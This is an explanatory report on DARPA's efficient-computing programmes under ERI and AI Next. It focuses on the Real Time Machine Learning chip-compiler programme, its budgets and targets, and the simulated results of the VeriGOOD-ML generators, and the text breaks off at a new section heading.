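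A chip that finishes a task in less than a fiftieth of the time and draws less power uses less than a fiftieth of the energy. DARPA's *ERI Programs* gives the goal as more than 50 times the digital performance "at power", presumably meaning at a fixed power, which would save about the same amount of energy. By the formula for whole systems in the previous section, a 50-fold gain is possible only if the new hardware affects at least 98% of the energy. That is easiest to imagine for a task that does little except fetch data. DARPA did not say in the announcement which tasks it had in mind or which existing chip it would use for comparison.

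DARPA also planned to get this performance from old manufacturing equipment. Its budget documents describe chips made with a 90-nanometre process that would compete with chips from advanced processes. The 90-nanometre process is two generations older than the 45-nanometre one used for the energy figures above. An overview of ERI by DARPA (2021) mentions carbon nanotubes as the new material.

Foundations Required for Novel Compute (FRANC) covered in-memory computing and depended on better memory cells. Y.K. Chen, the programme's manager, wanted "10x advances" in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, but Chen's statement doesn't specify whether "10x" applies to speed, density or energy. The memory was to be as fast as SRAM and as dense as storage-class memory, which falls between DRAM and flash drives. It could also avoid SRAM's power leakage in idle sensors.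 The six teams came from HRL Laboratories, Applied Materials, Ferric, the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Minnesota and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign.

### Specialised but programmable: SDH and DSSoC

When it announced the architecture teams, DARPA (2018) said it wanted to prove there need not be a trade-off between the efficiency of an ASIC and the flexibility of a general-purpose processor.

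Software Defined Hardware (SDH) was for problems that matter but do not justify a custom chip. People usually solve these with software on an ordinary processor, or with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with logic that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Both are less energy-efficient than a custom chip. An SDH chip would reconfigure itself while a program runs, to suit the data. For instance, it could arrange its arithmetic units one way for a matrix with few zeros and another way for a matrix that is mostly zeros. Wade Shen, who managed the programme, promised "near full-custom performance" without a loss of programmability. The teams came from Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Systems & Technology Research and five universities (Georgia Tech, Stanford, Michigan, Washington and Princeton).

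SDH had the clearest connection to AI of the six programmes. DARPA expected it to make data-intensive algorithms cheap enough for machine learning to be widely used in logistics, decision support and surveillance.

The Domain-Specific System on Chip (DSSoC) programme covered a narrower range of uses. Its teams, from IBM, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Arizona State University and Stanford, were to work out how much specialisation a given field needs and then combine general processors, ASICs and accelerators on one chip. Programmers would see a single system, and a scheduler built into the hardware would send each piece of work to a suitable processor. The first field was software-defined radio, in which a program does the signal processing that older radios did with fixed circuits. Like neural networks, it needs a great deal of arithmetic at low power, but spending on it does not clearly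 count as spending on AI.

### Cheaper design: IDEA, POSH and CHIPS

Users can benefit from an efficient chip only if they can afford to have it designed. According to DARPA's *Research Teams Selected to Lower Barriers to Modern System-on-Chip Design Announced* (2018), rising design costs were leaving the field to large multinational companies, and the Defense Department struggled to get the circuits it needed.

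Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets (IDEA) was to produce software that could turn a circuit design into a finished layout within 24 hours, with "no human in the loop". The software would also lay out circuit boards and multi-chip packages, and use machine learning to improve as it completed more designs. DARPA picked 11 teams: Northrop Grumman, the design-software company Cadence, Princeton, Yale, Purdue, and the universities of California (San Diego), Illinois, Utah, Michigan, Minnesota and Texas.

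The budget documents set a more modest standard for the quality of these layouts. By fiscal year 2020 the software was to be fully automatic and to achieve "50% power, performance and area" compared with the best traditional methods, which presumably means half as good. If a skilled team could make a circuit ten times as efficient as a GPU, the automatic version would then be about five times as efficient, still a large gain for a user who could not have hired the team. IDEA's priorities were speed and access, and efficiency would come mainly from the larger number of specialised chips.

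Chip designers reuse ready-made circuits called IP blocks (for "intellectual property"), but licences limit how widely they can do so. Under Posh Open Source Hardware (POSH), teams would write open-source blocks, including ones that mix analogue and digital signals. They would also write tools to check that the blocks work, because an undetected error could spread to every chip that uses the block. R&D World reported that the ERI team expected an effect like that of open-source software, with many more people able to produce application-specific designs. The ten teams were Xilinx, Synopsys, LeWiz Communications, Sandia National Laboratories and six universities (Southern California, Princeton, Washington, Utah, Brown and Stanford).

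Common Heterogeneous Integration and IP Reuse Strategies (CHIPS) extended reuse from designs to manufactured parts. A chiplet is a small chip that does one job and connects to others in the same package. With a standard interface, a defence contractor could buy most of its chiplets from commercial suppliers and design only the specialised one. Many products would share the cost of each chiplet design. Like IDEA, CHIPS contributes to efficiency by making specialised hardware affordable. It does not reduce the energy of any operation, and moving data between chiplets generally takes more energy than moving it within a single chip.

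### What the money records show

DARPA justifies its spending to Congress in yearly documents that give past and planned sums for each budget line, with a short list of milestones. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019; RDT&E stands for research, development, test and evaluation) covers applied research in electronics and groups most of it under the heading "Beyond Scaling". The descriptions of the budget lines closely match ERI's branches, though the lines do not name the six Page 3 programmes. HIVE, or Hierarchical Identify Verify Exploit, is an older programme for chips that analyse networks of connections in large data sets.

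| Budget line, in millions of dollars | Matching programmes | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Scaling – Materials | 3DSoC, FRANC | 16.0 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Beyond Scaling – Architectures | SDH, DSSoC | 22.0 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Beyond Scaling – Design | IDEA, POSH | 27.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 |
| CHIPS | CHIPS | 28.3 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| HIVE | HIVE | 18.0 | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Total | | 111.3 | 153.4 | 162.3 |

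The years are fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year. DARPA recorded the 2018 sums after the year ended, the 2019 sums were plans at the time, and the 2020 sums were a request.

A programme's full cost could be lower or higher than its line in the table. It could be lower because the Materials line covers both 3DSoC and FRANC, and the Architectures and Design lines include other work, such as keeping sensitive data apart on a chip and imitating outdated military hardware so that engineers can replace it. It could be higher because DARPA funds basic research and late-stage development from separate parts of its budget. The late-stage part of Beyond Scaling had $43.3 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $70.3 million for 2020.

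The $1.5 billion announced for ERI looks realistic against these records. DARPA's plans for applied research and late-stage development under Beyond Scaling add up to $1.34 billion for fiscal years 2019 to 2023, excluding basic research. Spending seems to have been higher. C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022) reported that the agency had invested about $2 billion in ERI since 2017. That figure may include older programmes that ERI took over.

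Planned and later funding figures differed, usually for administrative reasons. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists a planned $19.9 million for HIVE in fiscal year 2018, while the next year's document for the same part of the budget lists $18.0 million. HIVE was the only programme in its project to lose money, but this does not suggest that it was failing, since DARPA attributes the overall fall in that part of the budget to a transfer into government research schemes for small businesses.

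DARPA requested $192.2 million for applied research under Beyond Scaling for fiscal year 2019, and a year later the figure was $233.6 million. Congress had added $30 million for ERI, which DARPA planned to spend on hardware security. Counting ERI's whole budget as spending on efficiency would therefore overstate that spending.

Under DARPA's milestones, the Materials teams were to show in fiscal year 2019 that the first complex three-dimensional test circuit had an acceptable yield (the share of manufactured chips that work), and to make complete circuits at a commercial factory in 2020. SDH's milestones for 2020 still consisted of simulations and programming tools, and DSSoC's included an emulated processor that could run two applications at once. These milestones are targets and don't show whether the teams met them. DARPA also lists accomplishments for past years, but it writes those entries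 itself and seldom includes measurements that a reader could compare with those of another chip.

### What began under AI Next

All the work in the budget table predates AI Next, which DARPA announced in September 2018, the last month of fiscal year 2018. By then DARPA had chosen the teams for all six Page 3 programmes and funded CHIPS, and it had been funding HIVE since at least fiscal year 2017. The campaign may have continued or expanded this work.

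RTML began under the campaign in March 2019, when the Microsystems Technology Office issued a call for proposals. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA to Solicit Machine Learning Hardware R&D Proposals* put its potential value at $10 million. A list of programmes from an ERI conference groups RTML with SDH, DSSoC and HIVE under "Specialized Functions", so DARPA also counted it as part of ERI.

The campaign also supported small projects under a scheme called AI Exploration, which DARPA had set up in July 2018 to test new ideas within about 18 months. Highnam's slides count 18 such topics by March 2021. At least three concerned efficient computation:

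- PEACH was to build compact AI hardware that computes with light. Its design is a "photonic reservoir", in which light passes through a fixed set of optical paths that mix the input signals. Training adjusts only the weights applied to the output, so most of the network needs no stored weights at all.
- µBRAIN appears in Highnam's examples alongside the caption "insect brain-modeled hardware". An insect's brain is an attractive model for a small drone because it steers a flying body on very little power.
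- HyDDENN, short for Hyper-Dimensional Data Enabled Neural Networks, asked for neural networks that do without the multiply-accumulate operation and use simpler digital steps instead.

Unlike most of ERI, HyDDENN sought neural networks whose operations would take less energy. 3DSoC and FRANC chips would instead reduce the energy a given network used for each memory access. A HyDDENN network could save energy even on an existing chip, but it would be useful only if it matched the accuracy of ordinary networks.

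### How DARPA counted the $2 billion

Highnam's slides do not divide AI Next's $2 billion by area either, and the budget documents for electronics and information technology list no project of that name, so there is no official figure for the High Performance AI thrust.

Highnam's slides show how broadly DARPA defined the campaign. They describe it as $2 billion over five years and list 27 programmes "advancing AI", more than 90 "applying AI" and the 18 exploratory topics. Spread evenly over all 135, $400 million a year comes to about $3 million each, but HIVE alone received about six times that. The calculation is rough because programmes start and finish at different times, but DARPA is very unlikely to have counted the full budgets of all of them. Twenty-seven programmes the size of HIVE would cost about $470 million a year, which is much closer to the campaign's annual budget, so the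 $2 billion may consist mostly of funding for the programmes that advance AI.

The total is also in line with DARPA's normal spending on AI. C4ISRNET reported that the agency requested $412 million for AI in fiscal year 2023, about a fifth of $2 billion. The report does not connect the request with the campaign, so the match could be a coincidence.

Highnam's examples for AI Next include HIVE, IDEA, PEACH and L2M, a programme on continual learning. DARPA also lists all four as ERI programmes. Unless the agency divided their budgets between the two initiatives, the same dollars could count towards both totals.

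Comparing budget plans from before and after the announcement gives a better idea of where the campaign's new money went. In February 2018 and again in March 2019, DARPA projected its applied research spending for fiscal years 2020 to 2023.

| Applied research project | Projected in February 2018 | Projected in March 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human-machine work | $353 million | $680 million | +93% |
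| Beyond Scaling electronics | $767 million | $797 million | +4% |

The first project covers software that understands language, answers questions, reasons and works with people. DARPA attributed its larger request for 2020 to new AI programmes, which fits Walker's emphasis on machines that reason in context. Projections may differ from actual spending, and DARPA sometimes moves programmes between projects, so the percentages are approximate. Still, if the campaign had greatly increased funding for efficient chips, most of the increase should have appeared in the electronics line, which barely changed.

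The share of AI Next that went to computing efficiency depends almost entirely on which programmes one includes. If the $2 billion was spread evenly over the campaign, two years of it would be $800 million. HIVE, which Highnam's slides list as part of the campaign, accounts for $34 million in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, or about 4% of that. All five lines in the budget table come to $316 million, or 39%, but this assumes DARPA counted them all towards AI Next, including radio chips and general design tools.

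## What the RTML programme asked for

The Microsystems Technology Office opened RTML on 15 March 2019 to solve one problem with machine learning and another with chips. Engineers usually train a model before deploying it, and the model then stays the same even if conditions in the field differ from its training data. A data centre could retrain it, but a vehicle or remote sensor may lack a good enough connection to send back new data. Such equipment would have to learn on its own, within its limits on size, weight and power.

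The office thought this would probably require highly specialised ASICs. But designing a complex machine-learning chip takes months or years and a team that includes experts in machine learning, processor design and physical layout. Only a chip that sells in very large numbers can repay that cost. In DARPA's *Designing Chips for Real Time Machine Learning* (2019), the programme's manager, Andreas Olofsson, said part of the problem was that people who develop algorithms know little about chip design and chip designers lack expertise in machine learning.

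The split also slowed research. Most researchers tested new ideas in software, so nobody could easily compare the power use and latency of different learning methods on a chip.

### From a program to a layout

DARPA's solution was a compiler. An ordinary compiler translates a program into instructions for an existing processor, whereas RTML's would translate a neural network into the design of a new one. It would work in four steps:

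1. A researcher describes the network in TensorFlow, PyTorch or another common machine-learning framework.
2. A hardware generator simplifies the arithmetic, builds a circuit from blocks such as multipliers, adders and memories, and writes it out in Verilog.
3. Layout software turns the Verilog into a GDSII file.
4. The researcher gets estimates of the chip's size, power and speed within hours or days, and can change the network and try again.

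The whole process would run without human intervention. RTML's teams were to build the generator and connect it to existing layout software, such as IDEA's. The Microsystems Technology Office refused proposals for new layout methods, new programming languages and circuits that a standard factory could not make. It preferred open-source licences because it wanted machine-learning researchers to adopt the tools.

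The office did not expect ordinary DRAM to be fast enough for real-time use, so the compiler had to support memory on the chip, beside it in the same package, or stacked on top of it.

The generator also had to handle much more than the usual image-recognition networks. The office listed recurrent networks (which keep a memory of earlier inputs), networks that imitate the electrical spikes of biological neurons, decision trees, clustering and several other methods. Decision trees consist mostly of comparisons, so a grid of multipliers would be of little use for them. To cover the whole list, the generator would have needed several quite different circuit templates.

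The plan suited digital circuits better than analogue ones. DARPA claimed that specialised circuits, analogue or digital, can be 1000 times as efficient, but the software that turns Verilog into logic gates produces digital circuits. An analogue memory array could probably have been included only as a ready-made block.

### The targets

The programme had two phases of 18 months each. DARPA would fund the second only for teams that made satisfactory progress in the first.

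| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Hardware generator and finished layouts | Tunable generator and manufactured chips |
| Energy or power | Over 10 TOPS/W for inference at 14 nm | 200 microwatts to 200 watts |
| Latency | No figure | 100 microseconds to 100 seconds |
| Data throughput | No figure | 400 kbit/s to 400 Gbit/s |
| Accuracy | No figure | 0.6 to 0.99 |
| Variety | At least ten architectures | Several, chosen to cover the ranges above |
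| Automation | 100%, from program to Verilog | 100%, from program to GDSII |

In Phase 1, teams had to take their designs to GDSII but did not have to manufacture them. All the Phase 1 figures, including efficiency, would therefore be estimates from layouts. The generator also had to support chips up to the largest area that a factory's equipment can print in one exposure, a little over 8 square centimetres.

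### Real work per watt

In a footnote to the 10 TOPS/W target, the Microsystems Technology Office asked for "real work accomplished per Watt, not arbitrary peak mathematical ops/W". Teams had to count all the power the chip used, including power for moving data on and off it at full speed. They were to base the number of operations on the MACs in their proposed application.

Without the footnote, a team could have reached the target by adding arithmetic units that spent most of their time waiting for data. The hypothetical chip in the first section, rated at 10 TOPS/W but delivering only 4, would have passed. A chip that delivered the same proportion of its peak would need to be rated at 25 TOPS/W to deliver 10.

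The target of 10 TOPS/W practically ruled out 16-bit arithmetic, although DARPA did not specify a number format. At that efficiency, a MAC counted as two operations can use 0.2 picojoules, including its share of memory and data movement. In the 45-nanometre figures given earlier, a 16-bit integer MAC takes 0.8 picojoules for the arithmetic alone. If that fell in the same proportion as the energy of 32-bit arithmetic did between 45 and 7 nanometres, it would still be about 0.29 picojoules, and RTML's chips would use an older, less efficient 14-nanometre process. Under the same assumption, an 8-bit MAC would fall from roughly 0.25 picojoules at 45 nanometres to about 0.09.

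Memory made the energy target even harder to meet. At 45 nanometres, reading one 16-bit number from a large on-chip SRAM takes 11 picojoules, as much energy as the programme allowed for 55 MACs, so chips had to reuse each number many times. IDEA's layout software added another difficulty, because its goal was apparently to be only half as good as the best traditional methods.

The footnote covered the power of the chip and its connections but did not mention external memory, which DARPA counted only in Phase 2. Teams could choose their own applications and data sets, so one team's 12 TOPS/W on an easy network would not necessarily be better than another's 10 TOPS/W on a difficult one. DARPA called the efficiency figure "general guidance", because efficiency depends on accuracy, data and application, but then described it as a minimum threshold.

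### Phase 2 and its two demonstrations

The ranges for power, latency and throughput each covered a factor of a million. They were guidelines for how widely a team should be able to tune its generator, and no single chip had to reach all the best values. A user might, for example, set a power limit and ask for the most accurate chip within it. The compiler also had to search for designs that no other design beat on every measure, so the user could choose among them.

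The lowest power and data rate in the ranges, 200 microwatts and 400 kbit/s, work out to 0.5 nanojoules per bit, as do the highest, 200 watts and 400 Gbit/s. At 10 TOPS/W, 0.5 nanojoules allows 5,000 operations. ResNet, which the office mentioned as an example of high accuracy, needs 22.8 billion operations for an image. A standard input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 1.2 million bits, so ResNet needs about 19,000 operations per bit, almost four times what that energy allows. A chip for either end of the ranges would have needed a smaller network or better efficiency than Phase 1 required, although teams did not have to combine the values in this way.

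Phase 2 also had a stricter measure of power, which had to include external memory, cooling, power delivery and the connections to sensors. DARPA described this approach as "photons/waves to knowledge", meaning it ran from the signal reaching the sensor to the information produced.

For its final demonstration, each team would choose either high-speed wireless communication, such as 5G equipment working at around 60 gigahertz, or processing large amounts of image data where size, weight and power are limited. The teams would then have several chips made at a commercial 14-nanometre factory and measure their performance.

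DARPA wanted the resulting chips to improve tenfold on the state of the art in latency, throughput, and size, weight and power, but it did not name an existing chip to compare them with. The teams also proposed their own goals for accuracy, power, throughput and latency in the demonstration, so a team's success would depend partly on how ambitious its proposal was.

### The NSF programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a separate programme, also called RTML. It opened a week before DARPA's with the solicitation *Real-Time Machine Learning (RTML)* (2019), number 19-566. NSF expected to spend $10 million on 8 to 12 projects, all at American universities and colleges. Small projects could receive up to $500,000 over three years and large ones up to $1.5 million.

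NSF addressed learning in the field more directly than DARPA did. It gave priority to algorithms that could perform every stage of training in real time, because a system with fast inference may still learn slowly. It was also interested in systems that could estimate their own reliability and predict when they would fail, which matters when a machine's behaviour changes after testing. NSF welcomed more experimental hardware than DARPA did, including computing with light and with memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Large projects had to build their design as an ASIC or on a reconfigurable chip, but small ones only had to plan for it.

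The two agencies planned to exchange results halfway through. DARPA would give its Phase 1 compiler to the NSF researchers, who could use it to see how their ideas would perform as chips. In return, DARPA's teams would get the methods the NSF projects had developed in their first 18 months and use some of them in Phase 2. Four joint workshops, at the start and after 9, 18 and 27 months, were meant to keep the two groups in contact. A DARPA team that did not qualify for Phase 2 could still continue by joining a large NSF project, if that project obtained extra money for the purpose.

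The exchange depended on timing. The compiler would reach NSF's researchers when their three-year grants were half over, and any delay would leave them less time to use it. NSF's results would also have to be ready for hardware within 18 months, although some projects were exploratory.

One of NSF's small awards went to Iowa State University and the University of South Carolina for machine learning in systems that must respond in less than a second. According to Iowa State University's *New funding for real time machine learning research* (2019), the three-year project received $500,000, the maximum for its class, of which $240,000 went to Iowa State. Simon Laflamme led the work there. The University of South Carolina's *Dr Bakos Receives NSF Grant Award for Real-Time Machine Learning* reports that Austin Downey, a mechanical engineer, and Jason Bakos worked on the project in South Carolina.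 They planned both the hardware platform and a way of programming such systems. Small projects like theirs could not apply for the extra money to take in a DARPA team.

### Money, managers and dates

DARPA expected to award about $10 million, in addition to NSF's $10 million. That is about $3.3 million a year for three years, shared among several teams. DARPA planned to pay separately for manufacturing the Phase 2 chips.

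DARPA planned to fund RTML from its budgets for basic and applied research, but the programme is hard to find in either. DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), the basic research request for fiscal year 2020, has no line for RTML in its Beyond Scaling project. On the applied side, the closest match in DARPA's *Electronics Technology* (2019) is the Beyond Scaling – Design line, but its description does not name RTML either. If this line had funded all of RTML, the programme's average annual cost would have been about 8% of the $40 million requested.

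Proposals were due on 1 May 2019, and work was to begin on 1 October. On that schedule, teams would release an early version of their generators in mid-2020 and a complete one in early 2021. AIwire (2019) reported that tape-out would begin in Phase 2, which was due to start in April 2021. The final generators and working chips would follow by the end of September 2022.

Olofsson led the programme when it opened. By 31 March 2023, six months after the planned end, the project lead was Sung Kyu Lim, according to DOT&E's *RTML* (2023), a page from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. RTML may have run late, but the page is weak evidence of a delay because it describes the work in the future tense and repeats DARPA's summary almost word for word. DARPA now lists the programme as complete but gives no end date.

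### Learning in the field and automatic chip design

DARPA mainly asked its Real Time Machine Learning teams for software for designing chips, although the programme's name refers to machines that learn as they work and some press coverage focused on that goal. Route Fifty's *Machine learning on the fly* compared the programme to DARPA's desert races for driverless cars and presented the $10 million as funding for a processor that could learn in real time with the energy efficiency of the human brain.

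These are different goals. A compiler could produce excellent chips for networks that never change after training, and a machine could learn in the field on a chip that people had designed by hand. The numerical targets mostly test the compiler, and a team could have met all of them in both phases with chips that learned nothing after deployment. DARPA wanted the Phase 1 generator to support training as well as inference, but it set an efficiency target only for inference. Phase 2's targets for power, latency, throughput and accuracy also apply to a network with fixed weights.

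DARPA set no target that would have tested learning. To run such a test, a team could train a network on pictures taken in summer, switch to pictures taken in snow, and record how many examples and how many joules the chip needed to recover its accuracy. The team would also have to check how much the network had forgotten about the summer pictures.

Efficiency at inference is a poor substitute for such a test, because learning takes more computation. OpenAI estimates that a training pass takes about three times as much computation as an inference pass. At that ratio, ResNet running at 10 TOPS/W would use 6.8 millijoules to learn from an image, compared with 2.3 to classify it. The real difference would probably be larger, because training also requires storing each layer's results until the corrections come back through the network, and it often needs more precise numbers.

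DARPA had reasonable grounds for this emphasis. Automatic design would be useful even for networks that never change, and it can be tested with a few clear numbers. NSF was responsible for much of the research on learning, and DARPA had another programme, Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), to develop algorithms that learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. DARPA requested $16.2 million for L2M in fiscal year 2020 alone, more than it expected to award under RTML in three years.

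RTML's contribution to learning therefore depended heavily on the exchange with NSF, which could let Phase 2 chips run algorithms that adapt in the field. If the exchange failed, DARPA could still end up with a good chip compiler, but equipment in the field would be no better at adapting to new data.

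## What RTML's chip generators achieved in simulated layouts

One of the best-documented results of RTML is VeriGOOD-ML, a set of open-source tools from the University of California San Diego, Northwestern University and the University of Minnesota. The 2021 paper *VeriGOOD-ML*, by Esmaeilzadeh, Ghodrati and colleagues, acknowledges RTML funding and describes the tools as a way to turn a machine-learning model into Verilog "with no human in the loop". The team was still preparing its first chip, so every power and speed figure in this interim paper comes from layout software and a simulator.

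### One network from file to layout

To use the tools on ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the image classifier in earlier examples, a researcher builds and trains the network in PyTorch or TensorFlow and saves it as an ONNX file. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common format that lists a network's operations and shows which outputs feed which inputs. One entry can represent a whole convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image and may take millions of MACs.

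A compiler called PolyMath turns the file into a dataflow graph with several levels of detail. At the top level, a convolution is a single node, which contains the separate multiplications and additions. The compiler can therefore use a ready-made arrangement for a familiar operation, such as a tree that adds numbers in pairs, and schedule individual multiplications when it has no such arrangement.

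The compiler also needs a description of the hardware, which designers write in a small language based on Python. The description lists the arithmetic units, memories and connections, with the capacity, bandwidth and delay of each. The compiler assigns every operation to a suitable unit and merges some neighbouring steps. It then divides the data into blocks that fit in the on-chip memory and adds the transfers to and from external memory.

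Next, the compiler writes the chip's program by filling in code templates, which the team calls Codelets, for calculating, moving data, repeating a loop and controlling the order of events. The generator designs the chip from a circuit template by setting the number of arithmetic units, the number of bits and the size of each memory, and writes the result in Verilog. The compiler and generator turn ResNet-50 into both a chip design and a program for it, and the same chip could later run a different network.

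The step from Verilog to layout starts with a floorplan, a rough map of where the large parts of the circuit go. Experienced designers usually draw it from their knowledge of how the circuit works, but nobody has that knowledge when software wrote the circuit. Memory blocks also take up much of an accelerator and get in the way of the wires that deliver power.

VeriGOOD-ML's planner imitates a human expert. It groups related gates and memories into clusters, works out which shapes each cluster could take, and arranges the clusters to shorten the wires between them. It arranges them using simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it goes on. Finally, it fixes the position and orientation of each memory block. Commercial software then does the detailed placement and routing, although the team planned to replace it with OpenROAD, a set of open-source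 layout tools.

### Three engines

VeriGOOD-ML has three engines, which together cover some but not all of the methods on DARPA's list.

GeneSys, the engine for neural networks, combines a systolic array, like the one in Google's TPU, with a row of simpler units for the steps between matrix multiplications. Those units have no register file. Neural networks read memory in regular patterns, so the units can take numbers straight from on-chip memory without instructions to load them into registers. The design is a poor fit for algorithms that cannot keep a grid of multipliers busy.

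TABLA runs older statistical methods such as regression and recommender systems. Its processing engines sit in groups and exchange results over shared wires called buses. Neighbouring engines share a bus, while messages across the whole chip use a global one. A circuit called an arbiter decides which engine may send next. This layout suits many kinds of algorithm, but the engines must compete for the buses.

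Axiline turns one small algorithm directly into a circuit that needs no program. This gives up almost all flexibility, since a different algorithm would need a different chip. The circuit usually has three stages. The first computes a weighted sum, the second applies whatever function the algorithm needs, and the third corrects the weights so that the chip can learn. Inputs too large to process at once pass through in pieces.

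### ResNet-50 against the 10 TOPS/W target

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues laid out several versions of GeneSys in a 12-nanometre process, slightly newer than the 14-nanometre one that RTML specified. They simulated ResNet-50 processing 1,024 images one after another on each version. The first five columns below are their figures. The other four are calculated from them, using the usual count of about 4.1 billion MACs, or 8.2 billion operations, per image.

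| Array | Bits | Clock | Power | Time | Energy per image | Share of peak speed | Delivered TOPS/W | Peak TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 4 | 1.09 GHz | 0.44 W | 25.6 s | 11.0 mJ | 59% | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 16×16 | 4 | 0.27 GHz | 0.10 W | 89.1 s | 8.7 mJ | 68% | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| 32×32 | 8 | 1.04 GHz | 1.04 W | 10.0 s | 10.2 mJ | 39% | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 64×64 | 4 | 0.97 GHz | 1.31 W | 6.9 s | 8.8 mJ | 15% | 0.93 | 6.1 |

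The largest design performs 8.4 trillion operations (1,024 × 8.2 billion) in 6.9 seconds, or 1.2 trillion a second. At 1.31 watts, that is 0.93 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). If its 4,096 multipliers were always busy, they could do 7.9 trillion operations a second, for a peak of 6.1 TOPS/W at the same power. The true peak is probably lower, because busy multipliers draw more power than idle ones.

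RTML's target for inference was over 10 TOPS/W of useful work, about eleven times what this design delivers. Idle multipliers account for a factor of 6.5. Better scheduling alone could not have closed the gap, because a factor of 1.6 would remain even if every multiplier worked on every clock cycle.

The largest array has 16 times as many multipliers as the smallest but is only 3.7 times as fast as the quicker of the two small designs. Processing one image at a time is probably part of the reason. By ResNet-50's last group of layers, the image has shrunk to 7 by 7 positions, so the array uses each weight only 49 times before it needs another. External memory delays and steps performed outside the array also leave multipliers idle. Larger batches would help, but one image at a time is a fair test because RTML was meant for machines that have to respond immediately.

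It is less clear how much power the figures include. The paper's illustrations of finished layouts give on-chip power only, and the ResNet-50 results may do the same. The ResNet-50 results assume HBM2, an older generation of the stacked memory in data-centre chips. RTML's first phase counted the power a chip uses to move data on and off at full speed, but did not count external memory.

The omission may be small for ResNet-50. The network has about 25.6 million weights, or 102 million bits at 4 bits each. At the 3.1 picojoules per bit given earlier for HBM4, reading them all once takes 0.3 millijoules, compared with 8.8 millijoules for the whole image. Intermediate results that do not fit on the chip and the power the memory draws while idle would add to this.

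Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also do not report how many images any version classifies correctly, though they describe the 8-bit version as the one optimised for classification accuracy. If 4-bit weights cause many mistakes, the 8-bit design's 0.81 TOPS/W would be the fairer figure.

### Small models that learn on the chip

The other two engines are closer to RTML's original purpose because the team simulated training on both. On TABLA, they trained a support vector machine, a method that separates classes of data by drawing boundaries between them. The task was to locate a person indoors from Wi-Fi signal strengths and readings from a phone's magnetic sensor, using 11,498 records.

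A version with 64 processing engines finished training in 30.6 minutes at 1.28 watts, and could then classify a new reading in 0.21 milliseconds. Training used about 2.4 kilojoules, less than 1% of the energy in a 100-watt-hour battery. Doubling the number of engines shortened training by only 14% and raised its energy use by 28%, as one would expect if the engines were already waiting for data or for access to a data bus. Running the 64-engine version at a quarter of its clock speed lengthened training to two hours but reduced its energy use slightly, to 2.1 kilojoules.

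This shows that a low-power chip could learn a small task without a data centre. The simulation used a fixed set of records, so it did not test how the chip would adapt to changing conditions.

The results for Axiline, also for training, show both the appeal of specialised circuits and their limits.

| Algorithm | Inputs | On-chip power | Total power | On-chip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, faster version | 54 | 24 mW | 0.47 W | 5.1% |
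| Logistic regression, slower version | 54 | 13 mW | 0.31 W | 4.2% |
| Support vector machine, faster version | 200 | 46 mW | 3.42 W | 1.3% |
| Support vector machine, slower version | 200 | 27 mW | 2.04 W | 1.3% |
| Linear regression | 784 | 84 mW | 4.45 W | 1.9% |

The linear-regression circuit covers less than a tenth of a square millimetre and draws 84 milliwatts. The whole system draws 4.45 watts because of external memory, so the circuit accounts for only about 2% of the total.

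But the total depends heavily on the choice of memory, and HBM2 is an odd choice for such a small circuit. A linear model with 784 inputs has only about 784 weights, which easily fit on a chip, so what comes from external memory must be mostly training data. In the field, that data could come directly from a sensor. The system might then draw far less than 4.45 watts, though the sensor and its connection would also need power.

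The execution times for Axiline leave out the time needed to fetch data, so multiplying them by total power would understate the energy of a training run if the circuit ever has to wait for memory.

### Predicting a layout before making it

A generator can produce thousands of versions of a chip, but laying out one version can take several days of computing. RTML had asked for estimates within hours or days. In *An Open-Source ML-Based Full-Stack Optimization Framework for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2024), Esmaeilzadeh, Ghodrati and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of a layout instead of running it.

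Stopping after synthesis, when software has turned the Verilog into logic gates but has not yet placed them, is a shortcut that works badly. For four TABLA designs, the team compared power estimates after synthesis with those after layout, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that both put the options in the same order, −1 the opposite order and 0 no relation. The correlations were 0.61, 0.47, 0.07 and −0.20, so for the last two designs the early estimate was practically useless for choosing the version with the lowest power. For clock speed, the highest of the four correlations was 0.45.

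The team therefore ran full layouts for a sample of designs and trained machine-learning models on the results. The models predict a design's power, speed and area, and the energy and time it needs to run a given network. Their inputs are the design's settings (such as memory sizes), the target clock speed, and how tightly the layout software should pack the circuit. One type of model also uses a graph of the circuit's building blocks.

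The main result is an average prediction error of 7% or less. On GeneSys designs with settings new to the models, the graph-based model was off by an average of 5.4% for power and 4.3% for energy per task, with worst errors of 15% and 9%, respectively. Across all the engines and both manufacturing processes tested, even the best models were occasionally wrong by up to half. They also failed on designs outside the range of the training examples.

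These averages cover only designs that pass a first model, which screens out layouts likely to miss their target clock speed by a wide margin (10% for Axiline and 30% for the larger engines). This screening is sensible for designers, who wouldn't want to build such chips, but it makes the remaining predictions easier.

In one test, the team searched for an Axiline circuit that would use little energy and area. They then laid out the three most promising candidates, and the models' predictions were within 7% of the results. If the models work as well for other users, a search that used to take months could take days.

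All these errors measure the difference between the models' predictions and the layout software's estimates. The models learned from those estimates, so if the software underestimates a real chip's power by 20%, a prediction that matches the software exactly will too.

The paper also reports that generating Verilog for different versions of TABLA and GeneSys required "significant manual effort", so Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a less thorough method to check their models for these engines. RTML's first phase had required complete automation from program to Verilog. VeriGOOD-ML may have met that requirement for a single design, but as of 2024 producing many designs still took considerable manual work.

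### Gemmini and SODA

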